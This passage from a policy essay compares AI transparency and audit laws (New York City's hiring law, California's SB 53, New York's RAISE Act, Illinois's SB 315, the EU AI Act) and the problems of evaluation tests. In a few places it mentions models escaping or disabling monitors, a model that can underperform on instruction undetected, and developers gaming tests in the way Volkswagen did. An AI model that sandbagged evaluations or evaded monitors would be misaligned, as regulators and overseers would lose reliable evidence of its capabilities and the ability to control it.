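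How the department chose those 32 companies matters more than the number of errors. It took them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so even a careful review could not have found a company that had published nothing. The formula and the independent auditor have no effect at a company that never commissions an audit, and the city had no routine way to find such companies.

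The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it mostly had not looked. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it cited limited resources and declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller identified.

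Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while Timko and Schmidt say the law allows such investigations but the department has rarely conducted them.

The department has since become more ambitious under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and that in September the department announced a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that in October the department and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility for a violation by blaming an algorithm. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but no fine under Local Law 144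 appears to have become public by late November 2026.

### Repairing the law

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. It has had some effect on employers, one of which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its hiring software for jobs in New York. But job seekers get little from the audit reports. Students who looked for the reports struggled to find them among privacy notices and diversity statements, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to guide a decision. The reports also gave no impact ratios for human recruiters, so an applicant could not tell whether avoiding the software would help.

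Wright and colleagues would define coverage by the software's purpose. Any system that turns information about job seekers into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claimed to give it. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want employers to send audits to a public repository. This would help preserve old audits, which some employers had replaced with new ones at the same web address.

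A repository alone would not identify missing audits, because the city still would not know which employers should have filed one. It could find out by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software, much as California's supply-chain law requires companies that do nothing to disclose that fact. An employer that did not answer would then be breaking the law, and investigators could check whether a "no" was true.

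Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to notify candidates but does not require an audit. Courts there may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though they don't have to publish the results.

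### Why frontier developers are harder to miss

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits but could not determine which employers should have published one. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so an official could check in an afternoon whether each has published a safety framework.

SB 53 also defines its scope by computing operations and revenue, so a developer can't avoid the law by saying that its managers make the final decisions, as an employer in New York can. A company near the computing threshold could still dispute its status, since outsiders may not know exactly how much computing it has used, but the amount can be checked in its records.

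Null compliance could still occur with individual models, because each developer decides under its own framework whether a modified model needs a new transparency report. If an updated model appears without one, readers may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or judged the change too small to require a report. California could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring developers to publish that judgement and the reason for it whenever they release an update without a report.

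## AI laws that add outside audits or official evaluation

Newer laws on frontier AI cover so few companies that regulators can list them, and lawmakers have begun to have auditors or officials check what those companies publish. New York State has created an office to supervise developers, Illinois will require yearly audits, and the European Union can test models itself, but none of the three has settled on a common test.

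| Law | Common measure | Uniform format | Outside checking | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | Fixed headings | No routine checks | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Fixed headings; a state office can add rules | The office monitors compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
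| Illinois's SB 315 | None | Fixed headings; machine-readable risk summaries | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act calls for "standardised protocols" but contains none | The code lists what a model report must contain | External evaluators under the code; the Commission can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines and official evaluations from August 2026 |

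### An office in New York that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different kind of law from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the two laws now have the same computing threshold, definition of catastrophic risk, and requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

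The main addition is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will monitor compliance and can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the act, a general power that California did not give its own agency.

This power could be the most important part of the New York law. Without a new statute, the office could, for example, require each developer to list, in a uniform format, every dangerous-capability test it ran and how it ran it. A rule that prescribed the tests themselves would be easier to challenge in court, because the act lets each developer define its own thresholds and assess its own models.

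New York State also avoids the uncertainty about which companies are covered that made New York City's hiring law so hard to enforce. Every large frontier developer must give the office a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so developers will have to report sooner without having to report more kinds of incidents. An escape like the one at OpenAI in July would raise the same doubts about whether the company had to report it.

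### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Another law firm's briefing, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes it as a move from transparency to verification.

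The auditor verifies "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section repeats most of SB 53's duties for large developers, including publishing and following a framework and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore checks whether the company did what the act and its own framework require, but the act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework's thresholds are low enough or whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

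The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, and the company's framework must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. The auditor can report that nobody carried out this review, but the act contains no standard for showing that it was carried out badly.

The audit could still catch much that SB 53 misses. For example, a developer might run the same test five times and publish only the lowest score. The Illinois act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, so the auditor could find the other four results and report the published score as misleading. California also bans misleading statements, but it gives no outsider regular access to the records that would expose one.

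The Illinois act includes some rules to keep auditors independent. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor must name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act neither requires periodic changes of auditor nor creates a body to inspect auditors' work, a weakness American accounting also had until 2002.

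The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Safety audits of frontier models have no settled equivalent to the detailed standards accountants use for financial audits, so early auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with trade secrets and other sensitive material removed. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer can keep its redactions even when officials ask for access to the report.

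### Why two clean audits are not comparable

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each with a 40% chance of solving any task on a test of dangerous skills. Both developers' frameworks require extra safeguards above a score of 50%. The first framework allows one attempt at each task, while the second allows three and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The first model will score about 40%, and its developer will add no safeguards. If its three attempts are independent, the second model will score about 78% (1 − 0.6³), and its developer will add safeguards. Both companies have followed their frameworks exactly, so both auditors can sign a clean report. A reader who trusts the audits will wrongly conclude that the second model is about twice as capable, and more careful auditing would not prevent this error.

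An audit of this kind may even favour vague frameworks, since a company that promises little will rarely break its promises, and its clean report will look the same as any other. Financial auditors largely avoid this problem because the same accounting standards apply to every company. Such standards were in place when Germany's reviewers found errors in published accounts.

A law could instead require auditors to judge whether a company's tests are adequate. That would put pressure on companies with weak frameworks, but without a shared standard, each auditor would have to rely on personal judgement. Auditors would then disagree, as restaurant inspectors do, and a company's result would depend partly on which auditor it hired.

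California enacted two more laws on outside checkers in September 2026, SB 813 on independent assessors and AB 1405 on auditors. Better-qualified checkers make a report more trustworthy, but readers still cannot rank the results of even excellent auditors if those auditors use different frameworks.

The Illinois act takes one small step toward a uniform format. It requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". FracFocus, the registry of fracking chemicals, became easier to use when it published its data this way. However, the act does not define the fields. One company could report 58 in a field named "virology score", and another could report "moderate" in a field named "bio uplift". Software could read both values but not compare them.

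### Europe's power to run the test itself

The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the companies behind these models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not supply the protocols.

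Until formal European standards exist, companies can rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, before releasing a model. The report must explain how the company tested the model, what it found, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the code, independent external evaluators should also test the model unless, for example, it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

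These reports are mostly for the regulator. The code asks companies to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may learn less from a European model report than from an American system card. But the code also requires state-of-the-art evaluation and a justified decision that the risk is acceptable, so the AI Office can object to a weak test even if the company's own framework allows it.

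Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies.

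Official evaluation could provide comparable results before any law prescribes a test. If the AI Office gave every leading model the same biology tasks, in the same harness and with the same number of attempts, it could compare them directly, even if the companies had chosen different tests. The Act lets the Commission evaluate models but sets no schedule for doing so. Officials may also have to keep much of what they find confidential.

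American states have no comparable power. New York's office can write rules and ask for documents, and an Illinois auditor can read test records, but neither state's act provides for anyone to run the state's own test on a model.

### Federal plans and the state laws

An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they believe stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April 2026, DWT considered the California and New York laws prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override the state laws.

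According to the National Law Review, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports. It would set a single national standard meant to replace differing state rules. A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft that summer.

Illinois wrote its law to stop a weaker federal scheme from replacing its audit requirement by default. A developer can comply by following a federal rule that the state has designated, but Illinois may designate only rules that require independent audits at least equivalent to its own. This clause would not protect the audit requirement if Congress expressly overrode state law. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports.

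The states have come close to a national standard by copying one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, and that OpenAI endorses this route, which it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois has also barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). None of the three state laws prescribes a test.

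The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. However, California law would bind a company to the same promises if it wrote them into its published framework, so the accord may have more effect through state law than on its own.

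### Who could write the common methods

New York and Illinois copied California's rule that frameworks must address national and international standards. The body that writes the first widely accepted evaluation method will therefore influence every framework, even though none of the three laws would require developers to use that method.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, already evaluates some frontier models. It is an obvious candidate for official evaluator because it serves no single company. But people in the industry doubt that it has enough money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some of those people work for companies that would prefer to write the standards themselves, but a shortage of government specialists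 is plausible.

The EU's AI Office has more legal authority. It needs methods for its own evaluations, and any company that sells in Europe would have a reason to learn them. A formal European standard would take longer, judging by how slowly carbon accounting developed.

The largest developers are planning a third body. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards organisation backed by the US government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and intend to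 do so without government oversight.

The companies had first sought a joint scheme with the government, and the White House had drafted an executive order for one. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the draft stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

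According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation would meet a need that Illinois has created but not met. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies have modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and supervises it. SAFA as now planned would have no such supervisor, and nobody has settled who its members will be. In those respects it would be more like an ordinary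 trade association.

An industry body's members know the most about testing and can move faster than a legislature. Private experts also write American accounting standards, but those standards became binding because the SEC enforces them, and the experts do not work for the companies that use them. Developers who write their own test could set the pass mark just above their current models' scores, or choose requirements that small rivals cannot afford. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models.

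李 reports that the plan would also probably leave Meta, an important competitor, out of the first round of evaluations, though its models could come under SAFA's standards later if they became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected common safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Without Meta, the evaluations would cover only the companies that wrote the standards, so readers could not use them to compare the whole field.

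Other countries could adopt a good evaluation method quickly because few already have one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers with advisers from several countries, assessed public information about 24 governments. Most had set up institutions but were weaker on evaluation and on checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". It does not rank the countries or show that better-prepared ones suffer less harm.

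### Tests that wear out

A serious argument against putting any test into law yet is that a good AI test may be useful for only a year or two, while the statute requiring it may last for decades.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and Epoch had declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best models apart. A law that named the test at its launch would have relied on faulty questions for most of the next year, and the test would have become useless a few months after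 the correction.

SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully checked test can mislead people for a long time. It consists of 500 real programming problems. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated checks accept or reject it. Programmers screened the problems to remove unfair ones before the test's release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of those had checks that rejected correct solutions.

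That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points because of faulty checks. A model trained on the expected answers could pass those same checks, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A higher score among the best models could therefore reflect memorization rather than programming ability.

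Both examples are tests of general ability, but tests of dangerous capability may not last longer. OpenAI retired cybersecurity tests on which the newest models scored too high for the results to be useful. Saturation is less harmful in a danger test than in a mathematics test, because if every model passes a test of skill at making weapons, regulators at least know that every model needs safeguards. A faulty test that marks correct answers wrong would be worse, because it could make a dangerous model look safe.

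### How Volkswagen passed the official test

A fixed test also lets companies design products specifically to pass it. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the full emission controls only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

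Unlike AI safety tests, diesel emissions tests used the same measure for all carmakers, reported results in physical units and had a government agency supervising the results. Volkswagen still cheated, which depended on the test being predictable. The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in a few cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit.

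An AI developer could do something similar deliberately, by training a model to refuse or fail the official questions while leaving the underlying skill intact. It could also happen without any plan to cheat, if the developer kept adjusting a model until its official score looked good. A model might even do it unprompted, which is worth taking seriously because Astra could underperform on instruction without being caught. An inspector can find the written rules in the code of software like Volkswagen's, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether it would deliberately underperform.

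Governments kept testing cars after the scandal. From 2017 the European Union added tests on real roads, where traffic and weather vary and software can less easily detect that a car is being tested. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test scores with how models behave in ordinary use, including the cases companies find in their own logs of models escaping or disabling monitors.

### Standard methods before standard tests

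The argument against prescribing specific tests applies less to requiring companies to report how they tested, because details such as the harness and the number of attempts will matter just as much for future tests.

Requiring those details would also make the Illinois audit more useful. In the example of the two developers, each would have to report how many attempts it allowed per task, so readers would see that the first allowed one and the second allowed three. The auditor could check both figures against the records. The scores would still differ, but an expert could see why and ask the first developer for the three-attempt result.

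An official test can have an expiry date. A standards body might issue new tasks every year and run a few older models on both the old and the new sets. If the same model scores 80% on last year's set and 60% on this year's, readers know the new set is harder and won't mistake a newer model's lower score for greater safety. This costs more than keeping one test, and New York's charge on developers may prove useful partly because it could help pay for it.

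Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for companies to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Most FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and many were faulty. A secret test therefore needs reviewers who are independent of both the AI developers and the body that wrote it.

### A simulated market for AI tests

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market to examine whether secrecy works as its supporters expect. The market has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing roughly a month. In some runs language models make the organisations' strategic decisions, and in others simple rules do.

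Each developer's model has a skill level in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A test score is a weighted average of these levels plus random noise. Users care about the same six areas but give less weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated tests do. The tests give too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety later on.

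In the simulation, developers cannot see a test's exact weights, so they guess them, compare their predicted scores with their actual ones, and adjust. Over time, even without deciding to cheat, they learn where spending raises scores fastest and put some money into skills that count more on tests than they do for users.

The main result is the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfies the users whose needs best match the test. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed this gap for most tests but widened it for a few, depending on which skills the private version rewarded.

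As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 80 for coding and 60 for communication, and users value the two skills equally, so their satisfaction is 70.

| Version of the test | Weight on coding | Weight on communication | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 20% | 76 | 6 |
| Private, closer to users' needs | 60% | 40% | 72 | 2 |
| Private, further from users' needs | 90% | 10% | 78 | 8 |

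Both private versions hide their questions equally well, but only one describes the model better than the public test.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers built the simulated market. They set users' needs by hand, assumed that scores are simple weighted averages, and chose how private tests would differ from public ones. They also assumed that each developer publishes its highest score so far, so random noise can raise a published score but never lower it. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that these choices partly define the gap, and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast. The simulation also measures user satisfaction, whereas a catastrophic failure would mostly harm people who never used the model.

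The hypothesis is still useful to anyone designing an official test. A standards body could keep the questions secret but publish which skills its test covers and how much each counts, so that outsiders could object to a bad mix.
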